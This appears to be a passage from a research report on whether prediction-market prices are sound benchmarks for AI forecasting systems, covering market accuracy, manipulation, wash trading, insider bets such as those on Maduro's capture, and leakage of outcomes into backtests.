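Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) summarizes the results. Prices predicted the outcome better than chance in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

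These percentages don't measure the exchanges' relative skill. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many contracts on questions such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word, and prices on such contracts were the least accurate. After accounting for the type of market, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, though PredictIt was still more accurate. The share of correct calls also doesn't measure calibration. If every favourite on Polymarket had traded at 67 cents, perfectly calibrated prices would have been right 67% of the time.

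The price gaps that Clinton and Huang found are a bigger problem for evaluators. Contracts on the same outcome traded at different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were only weakly correlated. According to Blockworks, the researchers concluded that prices were "shaped more by the actions of traders in each individual market" than by political developments. A system's edge over the market could therefore depend on which exchange the evaluator chose.

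Clinton and Huang also report that the prices of Trump and Harris contracts did not add up to $1 on 62 of the last 65 days. This figure makes the mispricing sound worse than it is, because a one-cent gap counts as much as a ten-cent gap, and fees and spreads can make small gaps unprofitable to trade on.

Averaging prices from several exchanges helps less than one might expect. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the campaign and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair. Price discovery here means roughly which platform's price reflects new information first. If the other platforms mostly followed these two, agreement among the nine is weak evidence that the price was right.

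How accurate the markets looked in the 2024 US presidential election depends largely on which contract one examines. A week before the election, Polymarket gave Trump a 67% chance of winning, and he won. It also gave Harris a 73% chance of winning the popular vote, which she lost. *Iowa Electronic Markets* (2025) reports a higher figure from late September, an 85.7% chance that the Democrat would get more votes than the Republican.

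Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that FiveThirtyEight's statistical model scored better than Polymarket, PredictIt, Manifold and Election Betting Odds in the 2022 midterms. This is also weak evidence, because the results of races in the same election tend to be correlated.

### Economic data

Economic releases allow a closer comparison because professionals forecast the same numbers. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, turned Kalshi prices into forecasts of inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, using data since 2022. They compared the interest-rate forecasts with futures prices and the others with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points on the day of the announcement.

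| | Survey or futures | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi appears to forecast about as accurately as professionals. Its advantage on headline inflation is significant only at the 10% level, and its prices may have reflected news released after the economists answered the survey. Its perfect record on interest rates is weak evidence of an advantage over futures, because the difference comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi traders correctly thought a half-point cut more likely than a quarter-point one. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were close to those of the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters.

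Diercks and colleagues also tested whether Kalshi's full forecast distributions were calibrated. Low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than prices implied, but the evidence of miscalibration was borderline. They found no clear miscalibration for core inflation or interest rates.

### Markets against forecasting polls

None of these comparisons shows whether trading itself produces better forecasts, because different people use different platforms. Randomly assigning people to forecasting methods removes that problem. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events in a geopolitical tournament. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to trade in a market, give probabilities alone, or give probabilities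 as part of a team. The experiment ran for two ten-month seasons and included no superforecasters. Traders competed on earnings, and the other participants competed on Brier scores.

Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

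This result doesn't apply directly to Metaculus. The community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, but it doesn't weight people by their track records or recalibrate the median, and Metaculus users mostly forecast alone. The community prediction is therefore somewhere between the simple average that was less accurate than the market and the method that was more accurate. The experiment also doesn't show how polls would compare with a real-money exchange that attracts professional traders.

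A later study by Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock used data on 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The economist Robin Hanson summarizes it in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias. Forecasters who traded through an automated market maker that Hanson had designed did about as well as the best method for combining poll forecasts. They also did better than forecasters who traded directly with each other, mainly when there were few traders.

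The choice of forecasters made a bigger difference. When the researchers picked the most accurate 2% in one year and used only those people in later years, accuracy improved by about 14% to 18%, whether they traded or answered polls. (A commenter points out that Mellers and Tetlock founded a company that sells forecasts, so they have a financial interest in this finding.)

The study also found that market prices became more accurate when the researchers pushed them away from 50%. This is the same correction as setting b above 1 in Le's formula. So prices were too close to 50% both in the political markets Le studied and in this market from a decade earlier, which had different traders and no large sums at stake.

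*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a literature review, concludes that pooled forecasts generally outperform prediction markets. However, it notes that one of the markets compared, the US intelligence community's internal market, apparently had little trading.

### Metaculus against markets

There is much less evidence on how Metaculus compares with real-money exchanges, because they rarely ask the same questions. One question that both kinds of site answered was the 2024 presidential election. Just before the vote, Metaculus and Manifold were at about 50% for Trump, while Polymarket and the other real-money markets were at about 60%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. The author had been 90% confident that Metaculus had the better number. Trump's victory was slightly more likely if the markets were right, so by Bayes'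 rule that confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 88%.

Settling the matter would take many such questions. Suppose the true probability is always 60%, the markets say 60%, and Metaculus says 50%. The markets' expected advantage is (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question, but on any single question their Brier score is 0.09 better if the event happens and 0.11 worse if it doesn't. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 380 independent questions. Until someone has compared Metaculus and the markets on that many matched questions, there is little evidence for general claims that either is more accurate.

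Such a comparison would also need to use the same rules and times for both. A single trader can move a market price within minutes of a news report, while the community prediction moves only after enough people have updated. Comparing the two an hour after big news therefore mostly tests speed. Comparing them on a randomly chosen day also tests judgement, but it still counts stale forecasts against Metaculus. That is fair if the evaluator wants to know which published number to use, but not if the evaluator wants to compare traders with Metaculus forecasters.

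### Do the errors matter?

There is a good case for using market prices despite these biases. Bürgi and colleagues found average errors of under two cents in Kalshi prices, which can only move in one-cent steps. Fees also reduce the profit from trading on these errors. By their fitted line, a 75-cent contract is worth 75.8 cents, but a taker pays a 1.3-cent fee to buy it. A 95-cent contract is worth 96.5 cents and the fee is only 0.3 cents, so a taker could make a little over a cent if someone is selling at that price.

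Traders have had limited reason to exploit biased prices. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%, and most order books were too small to interest a professional investor. Biased prices can therefore last even when some traders know about them.

Markets also cover far more questions than any alternative. Surveys of economists usually appear once per announcement, and few give a full probability distribution. Kalshi's prices provide one throughout the day, including for GDP growth and unemployment, which previously had no market-based forecasts. An evaluator who rejects market prices often has no other reference forecast.

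Fees explain why traders leave a wrong price uncorrected, but a forecasting system doesn't pay fees when it is scored. Suppose a system copies the market on political questions, except that it forecasts 83% whenever the price is 70%. If Le's estimate is right, its expected Brier score on those questions is better than the market's by (0.70 − 0.83)² = 0.017, even though it does no political analysis. That is larger than the gap of 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the automatically generated questions described earlier. Correcting a 5-cent long shot in the same way gains only 0.0004. For evaluators who use the Brier score, political prices that are too close to 50% are therefore a much bigger problem than the better-known bias in long shots.

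### When to trust a price

Prices are most reliable for contracts on sport, cryptocurrency and economic data that close within days, have a narrow spread and depend on a published result. An evaluator can treat these prices as probabilities that are accurate to within a few percentage points on average, though the price of a single contract can be further off.

Political market prices more than a day or two ahead separate likely events from unlikely ones well, but they are probably too close to 50%. They are still useful as a reference forecast if the evaluator also scores a recalibrated version, with the correction estimated from earlier elections. Prices are least reliable for long shots that have months or years to run and little money in the order book, where a price of 4 cents could mean a 1% chance.

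Comparing exchanges gives a rough check on an individual price. If Kalshi and Polymarket list contracts with the same rules and their midpoints differ by eight points at the same moment, at least one is wrong by four points or more. An evaluator who sees gaps of that size across a question set shouldn't give much weight to an edge that depends on three-point differences.

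## What happens when traders manipulate a price or already know the answer?

Market prices can also be wrong because someone moved them on purpose. A campaign might want its candidate to look stronger, and a company that sells forecasts might want the market to look worse than its own system. Such traders accept a loss on their bets to get the price they want.

That loss is the basis of the best-known argument that manipulation does little harm. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes manipulators as noise traders, people whose trades are unrelated to how likely the event is. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and a manipulator buys 10,000 Yes shares at 60 cents. Each share is worth 40 cents on average, so the manipulator's expected loss to the sellers is $2,000. A trader who wouldn't research the question for a possible $100 might do so for $2,000.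 If enough traders respond this way, prices will be more accurate with manipulators in the market than without them.

According to the post, a manipulator's purchase raises the price if nobody else changes what they do, but accuracy improves on average because other traders expect manipulators and prepare to bet against them. In a formal version of the argument, traders allow for the manipulator's average push, so it has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate, because it makes research more profitable.

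The argument that trading corrects manipulated prices assumes that traders have their own information and enough money to act on it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated a market of 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. When an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, later trading removed only about 40% of the push, though it removed more when there were more traders. It removed none when traders adopted the market price as their own belief, because nobody thought the price was wrong.

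### A field experiment on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi then tested this on 817 real markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone, at random. This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

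The markets had 27 traders on average when the experiment began, and those with more traders recovered faster. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 25% across all markets. In the about 76 markets whose question was also on Metaculus, 47% of the gap closed. That fits the idea that an outside forecast helps traders spot a wrong price, but the sample was small, and the difference from the other markets was significant only at the 10% level.

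A smaller follow-up used 110 Manifold markets that ran on a currency redeemable for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved these prices up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Other traders again reversed part of the change, but throughout the following week, prices were higher on average in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down.

These results are compatible with the argument that manipulators attract informed traders. In the main experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money (worth $2 at the time) to move. Correcting such a small push earns almost nothing, so traders had little reason to do research. The experiment shows that small distortions can last for months in small markets, and an evaluator who records one price per question will record those distortions.

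Pushing a market's price by 5 points does little damage to a benchmark by itself. After a week, about 3.75 points of each push remained. If the original price was right, the remaining error adds 0.0375², or about 0.0014, to the price's expected Brier score. A lasting error of 20 points would add 0.04.

Deliberate gaming of a benchmark would be more serious. A developer who knew which Manifold questions a benchmark used could push their prices away from its forecasts just before the benchmark recorded them, and so appear to beat the market by more. If the benchmark scored systems by their distance from the price, the developer would push prices towards its forecasts instead. This risk is hypothetical, but the trades would be cheap. Averaging the price over several days wouldn't help much, since the price changes last for weeks. It is safer for the benchmark's designers to keep their choice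 of questions secret until they have recorded the prices.

### Large bets on Trump in 2024

In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, a few Polymarket accounts bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump, and many commentators suspected manipulation. The accounts belonged to a French trader, who said he was betting for profit and had paid for his own polls. Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation.

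One confident trader can move a price a long way without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose traders with $70 million between them think Trump has a 52% chance, and one trader with $30 million thinks he has a 90% chance. If they all have log utility, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, which is 63%. A manipulator with the same money could produce the same price, so we can't tell from the price alone which of the two moved it. Trump's victory also doesn't show that the large bets made the price more accurate.

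### Changing the outcome

Some people can change the event instead of the price. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he would say. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the CFTC has told exchanges that contracts on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a higher risk of manipulation. Benchmarks built on such contracts, like the test of earnings-call vocabulary in *Forecasting Future Language*, partly measure whether a system can guess what a speaker who knows about the bets will do. When a speaker responds to the bets, the contract is a poor test of whether the system understands the company, even if it is resolved correctly.

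### Wash trading

Wash traders usually buy and sell between accounts they control, to make a market look busier than it is. Several things encouraged this on Polymarket: people could open many anonymous accounts, the site charged no trading fees for years, and users hoped it would one day reward active traders with a new cryptocurrency.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, Columbia University, 2026; first appeared November 2025) looked for wash trades in Polymarket's complete trading history from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash traders close their positions quickly and trade mainly with other accounts that do the same. Closing quickly isn't suspicious on its own, because many honest traders do it too.

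The method first gives each account a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed out a position. It then repeatedly updates the scores with the formula

new score = ½ × (initial score + average score of trading partners),

where the average gives more weight to partners with whom the account traded more. Two accounts that close every position and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A day trader who also closes every position, but whose partners have an average score of 0.1, ends up at 0.55. The method flags a trade if both accounts score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market at between 0.8 and 0.99.

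Traders can inflate a market's recorded volume with very little money. In one flagged pattern, 16 accounts passed the same 95 shares, worth about $94, along a chain of 985 trades in a contract on US job growth. This added roughly 94,000 shares to the recorded volume in about a day.

Sirolly and colleagues classify about 24% of all shares traded on Polymarket as likely wash trades. The share varied by subject and by week, peaking at nearly 60% in December 2024, falling below 5% by May 2025 and returning to about 20% in early October 2025.

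| Subject | Share of volume flagged as likely wash trading |
|---|---|
| Sport | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Other politics | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency | 3% |

These are estimates, because nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. The method missed one account that sold 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times, using a new trio of partner accounts each time, because the account always kept at least 3,000 shares. The fall in mid-2025 may therefore partly reflect traders changing tactics. The method also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 presidential election, because it couldn't separate suspicious accounts cleanly from the rest, though the research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up around a third of volume in the presidential market.

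Wash trading distorts volume much more than it distorts prices. A trader who sells to himself doesn't end up with more Yes or No shares, so he puts no lasting pressure on the price. Fortune (2025) quotes Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, as saying, "Wash trading doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". Wash trading can still affect the last trade price. If the best bid is 52 cents and the best ask is 60, a wash trader can record a trade anywhere between them, while the midpoint stays at 56 cents. To move the midpoint for long, he would have to accept other people's offers or leave his own open to them, which would put his money at risk.

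Evaluators who select markets by volume can therefore pick ones that consist mostly of wash trades. The fifth-largest market in Polymarket's history by shares traded was on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election. It recorded 326.5 million shares but only $2.6 million in trades, and Sirolly and colleagues classify 98.5% of its volume as wash trading. Counting accounts instead of shares doesn't solve the problem, since 14% of all accounts did most of their trading in flagged trades. But the flagged trades were confined to fewer than 10% of markets.

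The fees Polymarket introduced in 2026 make wash trading more expensive, but only slightly for very cheap contracts. At the 0.05 rate for elections, the fee on 100,000 shares at 0.15 cents each is about $7.50. This is another reason to select markets by depth near the midpoint instead of volume.

### The bets on Maduro's capture

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. In the days before, someone with a new Polymarket account had bet about $34,000 that Maduro would soon lose power and that US forces would enter Venezuela. The account made a profit of about $410,000.

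Prosecutors say the account belonged to Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant who had helped plan the raid. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke had access to classified information about the operation from around 8 December. He allegedly opened the account on 26 December, placed about 13 bets and withdrew most of the proceeds on the day of the raid. Three days later, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account.

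The indictment, unsealed in April 2026, has five counts, including wire fraud and the use of confidential government information for personal gain. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that the trial should last less than two weeks. His lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, and they suggest that the trades could have been based on public information.

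The jury must also decide whether the contracts were "swaps", a type of derivative covered by federal insider trading law, or just bets. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that the answer could decide three of the five charges. The answer would affect how much inside information reaches prices, because a ruling that these contracts are only bets would remove one of the main legal deterrents to insider trading.

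Two other new accounts also made well-timed bets on Maduro's removal. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, summarizes their trading.

| Account opened (UTC) | Amount traded | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December, 05:05 | $33,933 | $409,882 |
| 2 January, 21:44 | $5,783 | $74,982 |
| 3 January, 03:42 | $25,090 | $141,620 |

The first account's profit is within a dollar of the figure in the indictment. The timing of the other two accounts' trades is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that their owners knew about the raid. Together, the three accounts placed an order for about 80,000 shares late on 1 January and six more of similar size around midnight on 3 January. The price rose sharply only after those orders, and the public announcement came at about 10:00 UTC.

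### How common is inside information?

The best evidence comes from two studies of Polymarket that Nechepurenko reviews. In one, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 210,000 combinations of account and market for large, profitable and well-timed bets. They estimate that such bets made about $143 million in abnormal profit between 2023 and early 2026. That total can include profits from luck or good research.

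Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested whether Polymarket accounts had made money through skill. They simulated each account's profit 10,000 times, randomly reversing the direction of its bets but keeping the events, bet sizes and timing the same. An account counted as skilled if its real profit was higher than at least 95% of the simulated ones. About 3.14% of accounts passed, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. In a repeat of the test on held-back events, 44% of the skilled accounts passed again, compared with the roughly 5% expected by luck. So a small group of traders seems to supply much of the information in Polymarket prices.

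This test doesn't separate insiders from good forecasters, and it leaves out accounts that traded on fewer than ten events. The Maduro accounts therefore count as merely lucky. To find similar accounts, Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for new accounts that had made large, profitable bets on a single event, and flagged 1,950 as suspected insiders. Nobody knows how many of these were insiders. Because an account has to make a profit to be flagged, the list will include some newcomers who guessed right and leave out those who guessed wrong.

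Nechepurenko proposes measuring leaks market by market, with a score for how much of a price's total movement happened before the news became public:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

If a market opens at 10 cents, trades at 55 just before the news and settles at $1, the score is the 45-cent rise before the news divided by the 90-cent total rise, or 0.5. The score doesn't distinguish a leak from a good forecast based on public information, and it depends heavily on when the news is assumed to have become public. Nechepurenko used a version of the score adapted to contracts with deadlines. For a contract on US forces entering Iran, it was 0.11 using the time of the event given in news reports, but −0.33 using a time one hour before the market resolved.

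*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) finds that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. Governments and companies often decide such things in private before acting. Fortune (2026) describes another example, in which a group of new accounts made well-timed bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on 7 April. Avoiding this type of question altogether would rule out many of the questions that benchmarks use.

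### An opponent with secret information

Insiders make prices more accurate if their trades move the price towards the outcome. The Maduro bets had only a limited effect on the price. If the three accounts held their shares until settlement, they paid about 9 cents per share on average, so other traders still thought Maduro's removal was unlikely while the accounts were buying. Insiders may have little money to bet, or may trade cautiously to avoid attention.

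Any such improvement helps someone who wants the best available probability, but it makes the market price a less suitable benchmark for a system that can use only public information. Suppose public information supports a forecast of 6%, insiders have raised the price to 60%, and the event happens. A system that forecast 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, and the market gets 0.16. Even though the system used the public evidence correctly, four such questions in a set of 200 would worsen its average score relative to the market's by 0.014, roughly the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mentioned earlier.

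The evaluator can reduce this problem by also comparing the system with an earlier price, provided the system forecasts only from information available on that date. In the Maduro markets, a mid-December price would predate all the suspicious trades. The evaluator can also report results without questions where the price moved sharply before any news. This means dropping questions where the move was wrong as well as those where it was right, because dropping only the market's successes would make the system look better than it is.

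### The rules

Wash trading is illegal on US exchanges, and *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that event contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must report trading in these contracts under the rules for futures and collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Polymarket has blocked accounts from trading with themselves since April 2023, but a trader can still use several accounts. It also says it reported Van Dyke's trading to the authorities. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties were considering a ban on contracts about war, assassinations and terrorist attacks.

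### When AI systems help to set the price

Automated trading is common, but there is no good public estimate of how much of it AI systems do. Rasooly and Rozzi report that bots carry out "a large portion" of trading on Manifold, where they try to profit from mispriced markets. But a bot can follow a simple fixed rule, and trading records don't show whether a language model chose a trade. Bots also don't guarantee accurate prices. Those on Manifold left much of Rasooly and Rozzi's 5-point price changes uncorrected for weeks.

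If AI systems come to hold a large share of the money in a market, comparing similar systems with its price becomes partly circular. We can calculate the size of this effect under simple assumptions. Suppose human traders think an event has a 50% chance, AI traders think it has a 70% chance, and the price is the average of the two, weighted by wealth. The evaluator is testing a system that also forecasts 70%.

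| AI traders' share of the money | Market price | System's squared distance from the price | System's expected edge if the true chance is 70% | System's expected edge if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.040 | +0.040 | −0.040 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.023 | +0.023 | −0.038 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | +0.010 | −0.030 |

When AI traders' share of the money rises from zero to half, the system's score against the price becomes four times better, although its forecast hasn't changed. The system's edge over the market is measured using outcomes, but it also shrinks, because similar systems have already moved the price toward its forecast. This makes a good system look less impressive and a bad one look less bad.

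The system's own Brier score on outcomes is the same in every row for a given true chance, so evaluators should report it alongside any comparison with the market. The Metaculus community prediction is a further check because it excludes bots by default. If a system is consistently closer to market prices than to the community prediction on the same questions, similar AI traders may have helped set those prices, or the system may have copied them.

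## How can an AI system and a crowd be compared on the same information?

A comparison between an AI system and a crowd is unfair if one side has seen later news than the other, even if bots are kept out of the crowd forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 70% on 1 June, when the market price is 60%, and an announcement on 20 June raises the price to 95%, where it closes. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.09, which is better than the 1 June price (0.16) but worse than the closing price (0.0025).

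The model can also have the advantage. In a backtest, where a model forecasts questions that have already resolved, its search tool may find an article from 21 June. The model will then forecast 95% and easily beat the 1 June price without showing any skill.

These timing effects can be larger than the differences that evaluators want to measure. If prices are calibrated, a later price has a better expected Brier score than an earlier one by the variance of the price change between them. Suppose a price of 60% is equally likely to be 95% or 25% three weeks later. The earlier price has an expected score of 0.24 and the later one 0.1175. The difference is 0.35², or about 0.12, which is eight times the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mentioned earlier.

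### Matching by date

The simplest remedy is to compare the model's forecast with the market price on the date when the model's information ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tried this with 15 language models and 208 Manifold questions, each with at least 75 traders. The models couldn't search the web, so Douven used each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The model's forecast on each question was compared with the market price after the last bet before that date.

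| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.266 |
| Manifold price in August 2025, the latest training cutoff | 0.132 |
| Manifold price at close | 0.098 |

The models' score (lower is better) was 2.7 times that of the closing price and twice that of the August 2025 price. Each model's score was also 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the price at the model's own cutoff. Douven concludes that the market's advantage comes from traders pooling what they know and not only from fresher news.

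The August 2025 comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. About 156 of the 208 questions had resolved before then, so the last bet before the cutoff, used as their "matched" price, was also their closing price. If those prices were as accurate as closing prices in general, the prices on the other 52 questions must have scored about 0.23 for the overall score to be 0.132. The models' average scored 0.313 on a set of 94 late questions that includes 48 of those 52. The market was therefore probably still ahead, but by much less than a factor of two.

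Models with earlier cutoffs give a cleaner test. Only 27 of the questions had resolved before the September 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 0.347 against 0.204 for the matched price. But a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, so the market outperformed a very weak forecaster. GPT-5.4 had to forecast events up to 18 months after its cutoff without access to news, and hardly anyone would use a forecasting system that way.

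Training cutoffs are also imprecise. Developers usually give only a month, and a model has probably seen little about the last few weeks before its cutoff, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. Traders, however, had read the news from the day of the cutoff. Some markets didn't exist yet. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about 55 questions had no bets by the cutoff, so Douven used the opening price, which the question's author sets and which defaults to 50%.

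Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, set one boundary for all six of their models. They sampled 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and labelled them "pre-cutoff" if they had resolved by the end of 2024 and "post-cutoff" if they resolved on or after 30 June 2025, leaving out the six months in between as a buffer. The boundary follows the earliest cutoff among the four Claude models tested, March 2025, so it doesn't protect against leakage in the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a listed cutoff of January 2026, and more than 40% of the "post-cutoff" questions it answered had resolved before then. To protect against leakage in every model, a shared boundary has to come after the latest cutoff among them.

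The mistake seems to have had little effect in this case. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the same "post-cutoff" questions, even though more of the answers could have been in its training data.

Li and colleagues compared the models with the base rate, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes, rather than with market prices. The base rate scored 0.216 on the later questions, and the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The models saw only the text of each question, so their forecasts had no definite date that could be matched to a market price. The study shows that the Claude models' forecasts contain useful information about these questions, but not whether they contain as much as market prices do.

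### How answers leak into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways later information can reach a system in a backtest, the most obvious being through training data. In Douven's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved afterwards.

This kind of leakage can also distort comparisons between models. On all 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of ten large commercial ones. On questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference was only 9%. Much of the large models' advantage on the full set probably came from outcomes in their training data.

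Li and colleagues found no such drop, and their Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions. The results probably differ because models remember well-known events best and Douven had chosen popular questions. Before the boundary, Li and colleagues' Claude models did no worse on the most traded third of questions than on the least traded third, but after it they did worse on the most traded third. Benchmarks of well-known events therefore need the strictest date checks.

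Telling a model to ignore information is not enough to make its forecasts comparable with those of a crowd that lacked it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, an experiment cited by Metaculus, found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore information and models that didn't have it.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if the model has seen no information from after the forecast date. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved and asks a model to forecast them as of January 2025. "Will this minister resign before 2030?" can be in the set only if the minister has resigned, because otherwise the question would still be open. A system that learned to answer Yes to every question with a distant deadline would score very well. The evaluator can prevent this by using only questions whose original deadline has passed, whichever way they resolved.

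Leaks are hardest to prevent when a system uses search tools, and even a low leak rate can matter. Metaculus discusses AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread at random and the system read 50 results per question, it would see at least one leaked result on 56% of questions. Many leaks would be harmless, but it would not take many harmful ones to produce a lead of 0.003.

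Backtests can also treat the AI system and the crowd differently in ways unrelated to dates. In another study that Metaculus reviews, a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions and the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's. Before recalibration, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

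### Saving the evidence while questions are open

To keep later news out of the search results, an evaluator can run the searches while a question is open, save the results and test models on them later. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* for 150 questions, 104 from Kalshi and 46 from Polymarket, starting on 14 September 2026.

The initial pool contained 6,754 markets, more than 90% of them about sport, all due to close within 14 days. Excluding markets that would close within 48 hours or had a price below 10% or above 90%, and using a language model to remove questions with vague rules or outcomes that were hard to check, left 279. The final selection from these covered a mix of subjects, time horizons and trading volumes, with no more than one question per event. With the near-certain questions gone, the market prices at the start of collection had a Brier score of 0.215,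 not much better than always forecasting 50%.

Every two days, a language model wrote up to four search queries per question. The queries were meant to find the source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the expected outcome might not occur. A program sent the queries to four commercial search services, added follow-up searches where the results had gaps, and saved all the results, 131,000 in total.

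Once the outcomes were known, each model read the saved results in date order and gave a new probability at each step, with access to its earlier forecast and notes. The program withheld the roughly 6.5% of results that showed the question's own market price, so that models couldn't copy it. The four main models came out before collection began, so the outcomes couldn't have been in their training data.

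Tao and colleagues repeated searches for 60 of the questions after those questions had settled, to see how much information about the outcomes an ordinary backtest would have leaked. A language model with access to the outcomes judged whether the search results effectively revealed the answer.

| Search service | Questions given away, no date filter | Questions given away, with date filter | Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score on filtered results |
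|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | – |

The worst figure, 92%, is 55 of the 60 questions. Exa's filter removed pages dated after the forecast but let through the 61% of results that had no date. A page can also keep its old date after its publisher rewrites it, for example when a match preview becomes a match report. The results Tavily had returned while the questions were open revealed 10% of the answers by the same test, mostly because the answer was already public or the judge had made a mistake. Gemini scored 0.224 with those results. A backtest using Exa's date filter would have made a mediocre forecaster look far better than the market.

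Date filters also remove good evidence. Only 37% of the saved documents had a publication date, so a filter that rejected undated documents would have discarded most of what a forecaster could have read at the time.

### Why the models trailed the market

The market scored clearly better on the saved evidence. The table gives scores for the last forecast on each of the 144 settled questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
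|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

The market price was the latest the exchange had recorded at the time of the forecast. In 216 cases this was the midpoint between the best bid and ask, and excluding them didn't change the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208 and still trailed the market. It did badly without evidence to read, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the outcomes.

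The models were almost as good as the market (within 0.004) on ordinary sports contracts, such as match winners and total scores. They did much worse on questions about subjects such as album sales, review scores and awards. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at distinguishing questions that would resolve Yes from those that would resolve No.

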